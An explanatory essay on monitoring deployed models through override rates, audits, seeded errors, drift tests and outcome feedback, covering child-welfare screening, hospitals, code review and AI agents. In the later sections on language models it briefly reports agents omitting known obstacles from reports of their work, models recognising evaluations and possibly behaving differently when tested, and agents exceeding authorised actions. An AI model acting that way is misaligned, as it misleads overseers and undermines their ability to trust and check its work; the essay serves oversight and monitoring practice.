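| Users also tire | 80% | 3% | 15% | 5.4% | 17% |

When only the model gets worse, the override rate rises from 7.5% to 10%, as a monitoring team would hope. If the users are also tired and reject less of everything, the rate falls to 5.4%. That month's override rate looks the best of the three, even though more errors get through than in either of the other months.

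Under the formula, if users' habits stay the same, a fall in accuracy raises the override rate by the size of the fall times the gap between w and r. In the example the gap is 25 points, so a ten-point fall in accuracy raises the override rate by 2.5 points.

In Allegheny, staff rejected 43% of wrong flags and about 34% of right ones, a gap of at most nine points. (A wrong flag is one the tool miscalculated, not one where the child turned out to be safe.) If the share of correct flags had dropped by ten points, the override rate would have risen by about 0.9 points. Cheng and Chouldechova counted 1,494 flagged referrals over 20 months, or about 75 a month. At that volume, the monthly override rate varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 5.6 points, roughly six times the 0.9-point rise.

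### Alert fatigue and automation bias

Hospital software that warns doctors about drug interactions has a similar problem. Doctors dismiss many of these warnings because they often concern risks that the doctor already knows about or considers minor. After seeing too many, some doctors stop reading the warnings closely, which is called *alert fatigue*. Suppose doctors reject 90% of useful warnings and 95% of useless ones. If the share of useful warnings falls from 90% to 80%, the override rate rises only from 90.5% to 91%. A high override rate is a good reason to redesign the warnings, but it can be nearly useless for detecting changes in their quality.

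Automation bias lowers the override rate. *Learning from Disagreement* gives the example of a clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without critically evaluating them. These acceptances look like endorsements but provide almost no information about whether the recommendations were good. A careful clinician working with a model that is right 95% of the time could have the same acceptance rate.

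The paper suggests detecting uncritical acceptance by measuring the entropy of each clinician's decisions (how evenly they divide between accepting and rejecting). This would identify a clinician who accepts everything, but it would not distinguish the careful clinician from the careless one, because both reject 5% and entropy depends only on the proportions. Telling them apart requires cases with known answers, which the paper also recommends.

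Vigilance may also decline as people use a system for longer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews evidence that long use of automated systems weakens the skills people need to oversee them. If so, w falls slowly over the years, and the override rate falls too, even if the model's accuracy doesn't change. A manager could mistake the decline for growing trust in a good system.

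Like Allegheny's staff, caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, did not accept every risk score. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of team meetings about 207 reports. The teams could see a risk score for some of these reports. They paid attention to very high and very low scores and largely disregarded those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their own view, they tended to explain it away, for example by saying that the algorithm gave too much weight to a family's past. The researchers found only two decisions that changed in response to a high score.

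This independence limits how much a tool can improve decisions, but it helps with monitoring, because people who form their own view first will disagree more often when a model starts making mistakes they can recognise. Allegheny wanted staff to agree with its flags more often, but if they had, their overrides would have been a weaker sign of whether the flags were right.

### New rules and new staff

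Rules that make overriding harder lower the override rate without making the model better. In Allegheny, screeners needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss a referral only if it was flagged. If the county had required a second supervisor's signature, the rate would probably have dropped in the month the rule took effect. Anyone tracking overrides needs a dated list of such changes, or they may mistake the effect of a new rule for an improvement in the model.

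Staff turnover can also change the override rate. Cheng and Chouldechova compared screeners who had worked at the hotline before the tool arrived with those who joined later, and found that newer staff followed the score more closely. Each extra point raised the chance of an investigation by about 1.1 percentage points for newer staff and 0.8 for senior staff, other things being equal. This suggests that turnover would reduce overrides.

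But newer staff were also less likely to recommend an investigation in general. For referrals with a correct flag, the county investigated about 11 percentage points less often when a newer screener handled the call, with a margin of error of about 11 points. If that estimate is right and half of the flagged referrals moved from senior to newer staff, the override rate would rise by five or six points, several times the effect of a ten-point fall in the share of correct flags.

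De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether people who had never worked without the tool would be worse at compensating for its errors. Cheng and Chouldechova found no clear sign of this. When an unflagged score was too low, senior staff were 14 percentage points more likely to investigate than when it was right, and newer staff were 15 points more likely. These figures have the same weakness as the original study, because the affected families may have been at higher risk.

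A staff shortage can also make the override rate meaningless. In late 2017, after several screeners had left or gone on medical leave and calls had increased, Allegheny's staff began sorting referrals by how serious they seemed before running the tool. Some that they had judged not serious received a high-risk score a week or two later. Comparing those judgements with the scores would have shown disagreements, but the staff hadn't seen the scores when they made them. The county wrote that it was "lucky to catch the issue at all", and it began to monitor how long referrals waited for a score.

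### Reasons, groups and random audits

Written reasons for overrides help to separate a fault in the model from a disagreement about its purpose, which is presumably why US bank regulators also asked for them. Allegheny found that many overridden flags concerned older children with long histories in the system, whose current allegations didn't look like abuse or neglect to staff. A sudden increase in notes such as "the score ignores three earlier reports" would instead suggest a data fault.

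Staff can write such a note only if they know what the model used. Allegheny's tool showed a score without its inputs, and De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that screeners might have found the fault if they had seen the inputs. They also warn that screeners might have trusted the displayed inputs and stopped checking the original records. The Colorado transcripts suggest that the reasons staff give can also be rationalisations, so it would be sensible to check a sample of them against the records.

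Tracking overrides separately for different staff and case types shows whether a rise comes from turnover or from one kind of referral. But Allegheny had about 75 flags a month and dozens of screeners, so each screener would have handled one or two a month on average, and only broad groups such as newer and senior staff were worth comparing.

Random audits avoid some of the distortions, because the cases are chosen by chance and reviewers have time to consider them. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes such audits for hospitals that use an AI judge, a model that grades the work of another clinical AI system, such as software that writes up doctors' visits. Clinicians would audit a random sample, and the hospital would use a *cumulative-sum chart*, which adds up small departures from the expected level, to track how often they disagreed with the judge.

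Suppose clinicians normally disagree on 5% of notes. In a simple version, the running total rises by 1 for every disagreement and falls by 0.075 for every note audited, but never drops below zero. At the normal rate, the total tends back towards zero. If disagreement doubles to 10%, the total gains 0.025 per note on average, so an alarm set at 5 takes about 200 notes to go off. The paper recommends reviewing the system, the judge, the grading rules and the mix of cases after an alarm, since a change in any of them could be the cause. It also warns that switching off a judge that blocks unsafe outputs may remove a safeguard.

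### Seeding known errors

The most direct way to measure vigilance is to mix outputs that are known to be wrong into the ones that users review, and count how many they reject. This gives an estimate of w, and outputs known to be right give r. Rearranging the earlier formula then gives the model's error rate:

error rate = (override rate − r) / (w − r)

For the tired users in the table, this is (5.4 − 3) / (15 − 3), or 20%. The calculation recovers the model's true accuracy of 80%, although the override rate had fallen.

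Doing this reliably takes many seeded errors. If users reject 15 of 100, the 95% range for w is roughly 8% to 22%, and the estimated accuracy ranges from 52% to 87%. With 1,000 seeded errors and the same rejection rate, the accuracy range narrows to 76% to 83%. The seeded errors must also be about as hard to notice as the real ones. If they are more obvious, w comes out too high and the model looks more accurate than it is.

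Allegheny's fault was in effect an accidental seeded-error test, but it included only 41 wrong flags. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider it unethical to run such an experiment deliberately on live calls, since a false low score could leave a child in danger. An agency could instead use closed cases in training sessions, or reveal each seeded error before anyone acts on it. But staff may be more careful in training than on a busy shift, so training results would probably overstate how vigilant they usually are.

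### Finding out later who was right

Once outcomes are known, an agency can check whether its staff were right to disagree with the model. Allegheny published the following results for referrals from December 2016 to November 2018.

| Displayed score | Investigated | Accepted for services, of those investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory flag | 61% | 45% |
| High | 47% | 41% |
| Medium | 42% | 37% |
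| Low | 31% | 35% |

Investigators, who could not see the scores, accepted 35% of the low-scoring families for services, not far below the 45% for flagged families. Staff were evidently choosing many of the right low-scoring referrals to investigate, including some whose scores the fault had lowered.

The table can't show whether staff were right to dismiss the other 39% of flagged referrals, because nobody investigated those families. Hospital records could help, since they exist whether or not the county investigates. Vaithianathan and colleagues linked referrals to records from the hospital that most of the county's children use, and found that children with high-risk scores had more injuries. The county could use the same records to check on children whose flags were overridden. If they later had about as many injuries as children with unflagged referrals, the overrides were probably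 reasonable on the whole. But serious injuries are rare, so this comparison would need years of data.

An agency can also test how well staff and a tool work together without judging individual overrides. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a field experiment in which families were randomly assigned to have child-protection workers who could or could not see an algorithm's assessment of their case. Harm to children fell when the tool was available, and the workers' discussions shifted towards topics that complemented the tool's inputs. A tool can therefore be useful even if its users often disagree with it, so a high override rate alone is not a good reason to withdraw it.

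## Language models and AI agents

Allegheny's tool produced a number, while a *language model*, such as the one behind a chatbot, produces text. An *AI agent* is a language model with tools that let it act, for example by running programs, editing files or sending messages, often over dozens of steps. Confidence, embeddings and overrides have equivalents for these systems, but the equivalents are harder to measure, and a change in them has more possible explanations.

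Errors are also harder to define. Mitchell and colleagues point out that long texts and code often have no single correct answer to check against. Suppose a shop uses a language model to answer customers' emails, and a customer asks how to return a jacket. The model could write many good replies. It could also write one that is polite and mostly right but gives the wrong deadline, and someone has to decide whether that counts as an error before anyone can calculate accuracy. An agent can also reach the right result after deleting a file it should have left alone.

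The model may change too. The shop rents it from a provider, which can put a new version behind the same name without telling customers. Settings also matter. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models, lists separate results for the same model at different "effort" levels, and some of its entries name a second model as a fallback. If the version, settings or fallback model changes, the shop's reference window no longer describes the system it is using.

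Finally, a loan application has fixed fields, but a customer can write to the shop about anything, so nobody can list in advance which features of the input to compare.

### Three ways to measure confidence

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the shop uses the model to sort emails into "return", "fault" and "other", the answer is only about one token long. The answer's probability then works like a classifier's confidence, and it helps estimate accuracy only if it is calibrated. Even for such simple tasks, confidence can be a weak signal. In Guan and Zhou's 2026 test on tissue images, it barely fell at the hospital where AUROC dropped sharply.

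The probability of a whole reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it falls as replies get longer, whatever they contain. If each token has a probability of 95%, a reply of 20 tokens has a probability of 36% and a reply of 40 tokens has 13%. Averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities removes the effect of length and gives 95% for both. But the result still measures confidence in the exact wording. If the model gives "30 days" a probability of 50% and "one month" 40%, neither answer scores above 50%, although the model has put 90% on practically the same deadline. Some providers don't return token probabilities.

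*Agreement between repeated answers* avoids the problem with wording. The shop asks the model the same question ten times and groups the replies by meaning. If seven replies give a deadline of 30 days, two give 14 and one gives 60, agreement is 70%. This costs ten times as much as a single answer, but a sample of 200 emails a day is enough to track the average. Repeating an agent's task requires a copy of the system, because otherwise the agent might issue ten refunds. Agreement detects answers that the model makes up differently each time, but not mistakes that it makes consistently. If the shop shortened its deadline to 14 days last week and the model still relies on the old policy, all ten replies will give the same wrong deadline.

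The model can also *state its confidence*, either as a percentage or by declining to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions that measures whether models decline when they should. A right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point and declining leaves the score unchanged, so a guess raises the expected score only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. In an exam with no penalty for wrong answers, any guess is worth making.

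The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, out of all those it does not answer correctly. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59% at maximum effort.

The fact that such a model answers at all is therefore weak evidence that it knows. If a is its accuracy and h its hallucination rate, the share of its answers that are right is

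a / (a + h(1 − a))

An answer multiplies the odds that the model is right by 1/h, which is only 1.7 when h is 59%. The table shows the effect on two invented sets of questions, an easier one with 60% accuracy and a harder one with 30%.

| Hallucination rate | Answers that are right, easier set | Answers that are right, harder set | Questions declined, easier and harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94% | 81% | 36% and 63% |
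| 59% | 72% | 42% | 16% and 29% |
| 88% | 63% | 33% | 5% and 8% |

An operator can observe the last column without knowing outcomes. If emails became harder and accuracy halved from 60% to 30%, the share of emails declined would rise by 27 percentage points for a model with a hallucination rate of 10%, which would be easy to notice, but by only four points for a model with a rate of 88%. This calculation assumes that the hallucination rate stays the same as questions get harder. The shop would also have to measure the rate on its own questions, because a model may guess more or less often about jackets than about benchmark facts.

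A model can be more accurate than its competitors and still have a high hallucination rate. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy of the 40 models in the first round of tests, 53%, but a hallucination rate of 88%. The lowest hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis has since listed is 1%, for the tiny model MiniCPM5-1B. Choosing a model by its hallucination rate alone could lead to one that declines to answer nearly every question.

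Agents can express doubt by stopping to ask. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This suggests some calibration, but the paper cautions that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. A monitor could still track how often it asks. A rise would suggest harder tasks or vaguer instructions, and a sudden fall after an update would be a reason to check what the agent now does without asking.

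An agent's report on its finished work is a less reliable kind of stated confidence. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that its two GPT-6.2 models were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra. Suppose a shop's agent reports problems in 10% of its tasks before an upgrade and 6% after. The work may have improved, or the agent may be leaving problems out of its reports, and the shop can only tell which by checking the work.

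### Clusters of prompts

To monitor what people ask, an operator can convert each prompt into an embedding and check whether the embeddings have moved. Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text*, described a method that the monitoring company Fiddler had by then used in its product for 18 months:

1. Compute embeddings for the prompts in the reference window.
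2. Sort them into k clusters with *k-means*, an algorithm that places k centres among the embeddings and assigns each embedding to the nearest one.
3. Record q, the share of prompts in each cluster.
4. Assign each new prompt to the nearest of the old centres and record the new shares, p.
5. Measure the distance between the two sets of shares with the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*.

With m as the average of p and q for each cluster, the divergence is

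JSD = ½ Σ p ln(p / m) + ½ Σ q ln(q / m)

The divergence is 0 when the shares are identical and 0.69 when they do not overlap. If returns, delivery and faults used to account for 50%, 30% and 20% of the shop's emails and now account for 30%, 30% and 40%, the divergence is 0.03. Unlike the banks' population stability index, it stays finite when a cluster is empty.

Gupta and colleagues tested the method on newsgroup posts, online comments and ten years of Amazon food reviews. Word2Vec, an older embedding method based on single words, responded poorly to changes in topic, while two OpenAI embedding models and the Universal Sentence Encoder responded well. Using more clusters made the divergence more sensitive, but the improvement levelled off at between six and ten clusters. These experiments measured how strongly the divergence responded to a change in the texts, so they don't show whether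 any model would have answered the new texts less well.

Using the old centres can mislabel or hide new topics. If the shop starts selling bicycles, emails about brakes have no cluster of their own and go to the nearest old centre, perhaps "faults". The shop would see a rise in faults and might blame its jackets. If the new emails spread over the old clusters in the usual proportions, the divergence would not change. Also tracking the average distance from each prompt to its nearest centre would help, because the bicycle emails would probably lie far from all of them.

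A new topic doesn't necessarily make emails harder to answer. Before Christmas, the shop may get hundreds of emails about opening hours, which the model can answer perfectly. Meanwhile, customers who used to ask how long they have to return a jacket may start asking whether they can return one that was a gift, has already been exchanged once and has been worn. These emails probably stay in the returns cluster, but a correct reply now has to combine several rules.

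Topic alone doesn't measure difficulty. In its 2026 study, Anthropic grouped nearly a million agent actions into clusters and had its own model, Claude, rate them from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy (how independently the agent acted). The researchers also sorted tasks in Claude Code sessions by complexity. The shop could have a model rate the difficulty of each email and then watch the average within each cluster. If the mix of topics is steady but the returns emails have become more difficult, it should check the replies about returns first. The ratings are a model's judgements, though, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's researchers from checking the underlying data by hand. The shop would also have to keep the rating model fixed, because an update could change the ratings in a way that looks like a change in the customers.

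### What counts as an override

People who use language models rarely press a button marked "reject". They show disagreement in other ways, and each has an innocent explanation too.

| What the user does | Possible fault | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Edits the text | The reply gave a wrong deadline | The user prefers a warmer tone |
| Asks for a new answer | The answer was useless | The user wants several versions to choose from |
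| Refuses an agent's action | The action was dangerous | The user has changed the plan |
| Interrupts an agent | The agent misunderstood the task | The user already has enough |
| Reverts code | The code broke something | The company has dropped the feature |

Users also miss errors. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. An update that made replies more fluent but less accurate could therefore lead users to make fewer edits.

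Claude Code asks permission by default before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests. It also describes "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. As with acceptance rates among doctors, the 93% could reflect a good agent, inattentive users or both.

Users can also let the agent act without asking. Anthropic found that new users approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and users who had reached 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. This change alone would make refusals rarer, even if the agent and the users' judgement stayed the same. For example, if users refuse 7% of requests and all sessions contain the same number of actions, raising the share of automatic sessions from 20% to 40% cuts refusals from 5.6% to 4.2% of all actions.

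By contrast, interruptions rose with experience, from 5% of *turns* among users with around 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. A turn is the agent's work between one instruction and its next stop. The researchers attribute this to beginners checking each step beforehand, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users would therefore appear to object less than beginners if a monitoring team tracked only refusals, and more if it tracked only interruptions.

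The mix of users matters for the same reason. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026. Suppose existing users each interrupt 9% of turns, and an equal number of beginners join who interrupt 5%. If both groups are equally active, the overall rate falls to 7% even though the model hasn't changed, and a manager could easily mistake the drop for an improvement in the model. Reporting separate rates for new and experienced users prevents this mistake.

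Experience may not explain the whole difference between the groups. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic released new models during that period, so a user's 750th session probably involved a newer model than their tenth. People who disliked the agent may also have left before their 750th session.

The reasons users interrupt an agent help to separate its faults from their habits. Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, users supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% they had received enough help to continue alone. If a third of interruptions are corrections, they account for about three percentage points of a 9% interruption rate. Doubling them would raise the overall rate only to 12% if other interruptions stayed constant.

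A fall in interventions can also be a good sign. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate makes the drop reassuring, because interventions would also fall if staff stopped checking the agent's work.

Anthropic has since offered an "auto mode", in which a second model approves or blocks risky actions in place of the user. The number of blocked actions is another signal, but a noisy one. In tests, the second model blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by mistake and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. If 10 of every 10,000 actions were dangerous, it would block about 48, of which 40 would be harmless. If dangerous actions doubled, it would block about 57, but chance alone moves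 the count by about seven either way.

### Twice the code and no more reverts

At software companies, an override can also come later, when someone undoes code that is already in use. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The monthly number of *pull requests* per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. A pull request is a set of proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before it is added to the shared code.

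The company doubled its output, while the share of pull requests that were reverts, meaning that they undid an earlier change, fell slightly. But its engineers were also reviewing much less of the code, so the lower share of reverts may not mean that quality held up.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
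| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The company's number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold, but its pool of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that no human reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, so the number without human review grew roughly ninefold.

He and colleagues argue that if lenient review had let more faulty code through, reverts and follow-up fixes would have increased. That holds for code that fails visibly. When a change takes a website down, someone reverts it within hours, however little attention the reviewer paid. But engineers revert a subtler fault only if they notice it and trace it to the change:

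share reverted = share faulty × share of faults that someone finds and reverts

The revert rate depends on how many changes are faulty and what share of those engineers find and revert. Like the override rate in Allegheny, it doesn't show which factor has changed. The rate is 2% if 4% of changes are faulty and engineers find and revert half of them, but it is also 2% if 8% are faulty and they find and revert a quarter. Thin review can raise the first factor and lower the second, because it lets more faults through and leaves fewer people who know the code well enough to find them.

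Engineers may also repair a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one, particularly when AI makes new code easy to write. The researchers estimated that bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Without the company's records of reported bugs, they could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. But they found that in the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same body of code than a new feature. This is evidence against a wave of quick repairs, although it does not cover faults that surface later or that someone else fixes.

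Rapid growth also lowers the revert share, because reverts apply to code from an earlier month, when there was less of it. Growth of 3.1 times over about 13 months is around 9% a month. If reverts come one month after the change, the share is about 8% lower than it would be without growth, and if they come after three months, about 22% lower. This effect could hide a small increase in the revert rate but not a doubling.

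Some of the evidence suggests that reviewers were attentive. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to go from first review to approval. But AI-written pull requests made up about 90% of the total by the end, and a comparison within each month can't rule out that reviewers were paying less attention to all pull requests.

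The decline in review extends beyond one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Pull requests with traceable AI use were typically about eight percentage points less likely to have a human review than the rest. By June 2026, reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes, and 46% as many on changes without traceable AI use, as they had on all changes in early 2024.

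He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly, and they note that reverts don't capture defects, incidents or code that is hard to maintain. This seems right, because the flat revert rate is decent evidence that AI-written code did not cause a sudden rise in obvious breakages, but not a good way to detect slower problems. The company could have engineers closely examine a random sample of accepted changes, including those that nobody commented on, and track the share with faults. Dividing the revert rate by that share would also roughly estimate what proportion of faults its engineers normally find.

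### Scheduled test prompts

Users' behaviour is a poor way to detect a new model version, because so much else changes at the same time. Using company logs that did not record which model each developer used, He and colleagues tried to estimate the effects of three model releases. They could not separate these effects from the steady growth in AI use. As a check, they repeated the analysis with a made-up release date in August 2025, when no new model came out, and found an apparent effect as large as those of the real releases.

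A fixed set of test prompts with known answers avoids this problem. The shop could write 200 emails whose correct replies it knows, send them to the model every night with the same settings, and count the right answers. Because customers don't affect the score, an overnight drop means something in the system has changed. Running the same prompts through the shop's full system and directly through the provider's model helps locate the cause. If only the full system gets worse, the shop should check its own instructions and the documents it gives the model.

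Because the prompts stay the same, the shop can compare results one prompt at a time. Suppose the model gets 180 of 200 right one night and 168 the next, with 15 prompts going from right to wrong and three from wrong to right. If nothing had changed, each of those 18 would have been equally likely to go either way, and a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. A test that treats the two nights as separate samples gives a p-value of about 7%, which would not trigger an alarm at the usual 5% threshold. Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so the shop should first repeat the test on an unchanged model to learn how many answers normally switch.

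The answers must be easy to check. For the shop, they could be deadlines or amounts of money. A coding agent can work on a copy of a real project, where an automatic test shows whether the program runs correctly. Such tests reveal little about tone or clarity, and they can miss side effects, such as a deleted file, unless someone adds a check for them.

The set also needs maintenance. When the shop changes its returns policy, some of the known answers become wrong. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy from its test, and most models then scored lower although they had not got worse. A shop that replaces prompts should run the old and new sets on the same model before it compares scores. The shop also has a reason to keep easy prompts that a benchmark would drop, because a sudden failure on a question the model has answered correctly for a year is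 a clear warning.

If the prompts become public, a later model may have seen the answers in training. Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' scores on its public and private questions and found a correlation of 0.991. Publishing the questions had therefore hardly affected how the models ranked, though it could have raised all their scores by a similar amount.

Models may also recognise a test. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of being aware of evaluations than GPT-6 Astra. A model that behaves differently when it detects a test could pass every nightly test and still treat customers worse. Tests should be harder to recognise if they copy the form of real emails, including spelling mistakes, and are mixed with ordinary traffic.

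A fixed set of test prompts, however good, cannot detect a change in what customers ask. If the shop starts selling bicycles and the model gives dangerous advice about brakes, the nightly score stays at 90%, because none of the 200 test emails mentions a bicycle. The embeddings of real emails might reveal the new topic, and customers who know about brakes might object to the advice. The shop would then have to write bicycle questions, have a mechanic answer them, and add them to the test set.

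## Early signals compared with waiting for labelled outcomes

A hospital that suspects its pneumonia classifier has got worse can act on the signals it has, for example by switching the classifier off. It can instead keep using the classifier while it waits for outcomes. Or it can run a *labelled audit*, in which radiologists diagnose a random sample of recent films without seeing the classifier's answers.

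### How many cases an audit needs

Suppose the classifier used to be right on 90% of films, and the hospital wants to know whether its accuracy has fallen to 85%. The number of films to label is

n = ((1.645 × √(a(1 − a)) + 0.842 × √(b(1 − b))) / (a − b))²

where a is the old accuracy and b the accuracy after the fall. The 1.645 keeps the false alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.842 gives the audit an 80% chance of detecting the fall. The result is about 250 films. If nothing had changed, radiologists would expect to find 25 errors among them, and about 33 or more would be evidence of a fall.

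| Accuracy falls from 90% to | Films to label |
|---|---|
| 88% | about 1,500 |
| 85% | about 250 |
| 80% | about 70 |
| 60% | about a dozen |

Large failures are quick to find. If accuracy has dropped to 60%, as in the hypothetical example of an infection that doesn't show on films, one radiologist could discover it in about an hour.

An audit often needs more films than this. The formula assumes the old accuracy is known exactly. If the hospital has to estimate it from a sample too, it needs about 540 films from each period. Radiologists' mistakes also raise the number. If they mislabel a tenth of the films at random, a real fall of five points looks like a fall of four, and the audit needs about 600 films. Rare diseases require the most labelling. Detecting a fall in recall from 90% to 80% takes about 70 ill patients, so if 2% of patients are ill, radiologists would have to label about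 3,500 films.

The harm from waiting depends on how many cases the model handles in the meantime. Suppose the classifier reads 250 films a week and confirmed diagnoses take 12 months. A five-point fall in accuracy then causes 12 or 13 extra errors a week. With an immediate audit, the hospital spends a week collecting films and perhaps another labelling them, and the classifier makes about 25 extra errors in that time. Waiting gives the hospital the same 250 labels for the first affected week, but a year later, after about 660 extra errors.

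Experts can't audit a prediction about the future in this way. An underwriter who rereads a loan application produces only another prediction, so the lender still has to wait to see which borrowers default.

### How often an alarm is right

Acting on a signal is faster than an audit, but most alarms may be false. Take a drift test that catches 97% of harmful shifts and raises a false alarm in 5% of all other windows. (The embedding test used by Badea and colleagues raised alarms at this rate for altered X-rays, harmful or not.) If one weekly window in 100 holds a harmful shift, then 100 windows produce an average of 0.97 correct alarms and 99 × 0.05 = 4.95 false ones. The share of alarms that are right is

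0.97 / (0.97 + 4.95) = 16%

or about one in six.

At a stricter threshold of 1%, the same embedding test still detected 90% of the image changes. With those figures, 48% of alarms would be right, nearly triple the share at the looser threshold, with only a slightly lower detection rate. Testing every day instead of every week would lower that share, because it adds false alarms without adding harmful shifts.

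Harmless changes also lower the share of correct alarms. If ten of the 100 windows contain a harmless change, such as a new scanner, that the 5% test detects as easily as a harmful shift, only one alarm in 16 is correct. If half of all harmful shifts are concept shifts that leave the inputs and outputs unchanged, the test catches those only by chance. Its overall detection rate then drops to 51%, and only one alarm in 11 is correct even without the new scanners.

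These figures depend on how common harmful shifts are, which a hospital rarely knows in advance. If one window in ten contained a harmful shift, 68% of the 5% test's alarms would be right. A hospital that records what it finds after each alarm can gradually estimate what share of its own alarms are right.

### Auditing before switching off

When one alarm in six is right, an automatic shutdown is worthwhile only if a necessary shutdown prevents more than five times the harm that an unnecessary one causes. Suppose doctors working without the classifier are right on 80% of films. Switching off a classifier that is still 90% accurate then causes 25 extra errors a week, so five false alarms, each followed by a four-week shutdown, cause about 500. In this example the shutdown does harm even when the alarm is right, because a classifier at 85% is still more accurate than the doctors alone. Michigan's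 hospital lost little by switching off its sepsis alerts because doctors rarely learned anything new from them.

During an audit, the classifier runs for another week while radiologists label 250 films. The audit confirms 80% of correct alarms and 5% of false ones, so 76% of confirmed alarms are correct, compared with 16% of all alarms. If a second audit also confirmed them, the share would rise to 98%.

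The table compares the options over 100 weeks that include one five-point fall in accuracy. It assumes that labelling takes a week and that the drift test can detect the shift.

| Course | Films labelled | Average time to detect the fall | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for outcomes | 0 | 53 weeks | about 660 |
| Audit every 13 weeks | about 1,900 | 11 weeks | about 130 |
| Audit after every alarm | about 1,500 | 2 weeks | about 30 |
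| Audit every week | 25,000 | 2 weeks | about 30 |

Auditing after every alarm finds the fall about as quickly as auditing every week, with 6% of the labels. But if the cause is a concept shift that the drift test can't detect, an audit starts only when a false alarm triggers one, about every 20 weeks. Scheduled audits are therefore worth running as well. Doing both would take about 34 labelled films a week, or less than three hours of a radiologist's time at five minutes per film.

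### When treatment prevents the predicted event

Even complete outcome data can mislead about how well a model performs. In *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) pointed out that when people act on a model's predictions, they change the outcomes later used to judge it. They warned that the better the model and the treatment work, the faster the model will appear to get worse.

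Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients as likely to deteriorate, and 50 of them would without treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent 40 of those 50 from deteriorating. Of the 900 unflagged patients, 20 deteriorate.

| | Without treatment | With treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 50 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 20 of 900 | 20 of 900 |
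| Accuracy | 93% | 89% |
| Precision | 50% | 10% |
| AUROC | 0.83 | 0.62 |

The model made the same predictions in both columns, and using it spared 40 patients. A team that looked only at recorded outcomes would conclude that the model had failed.

*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* produced the same effect in a simulation based on a published model. The researchers assumed that doctors treated some patients the model flagged and that some treatments worked, and changed the recorded outcomes accordingly. AUROC dropped significantly as treatment became more frequent and effective, although the model's real predictive ability had not changed. The paper warns that a hospital could respond by updating or abandoning a model that works.

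A harmful model can look accurate. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival. The hospital doesn't offer ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to patients whose predicted chance is below 10%. The patient goes without it and dies, which seems to confirm the prediction. If developers retrain the model on such cases, it predicts even lower survival for the next patient.

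*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) sets out when accurate models can cause harm, and shows that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is not useful for deciding on treatment. If patients with a predicted risk of 30% have the event 30% of the time in both periods, using the model has not changed how often they have it. A fall in AUROC after deployment may indicate a benefit, so AUROC alone can't show whether a model whose predictions lead to treatment is helping patients.

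One possible solution is to monitor only patients who received no treatment. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) explains that this can produce too many false alarms, partly because most untreated patients had low predicted risks. The paper develops a cumulative-sum chart that remains valid under certain assumptions about how doctors choose whom to treat. It also uses simulations to study how too much trust in a model can delay detecting a real decline in its performance. If doctors treat everyone the model flags, no untreated high-risk patients are left to check.

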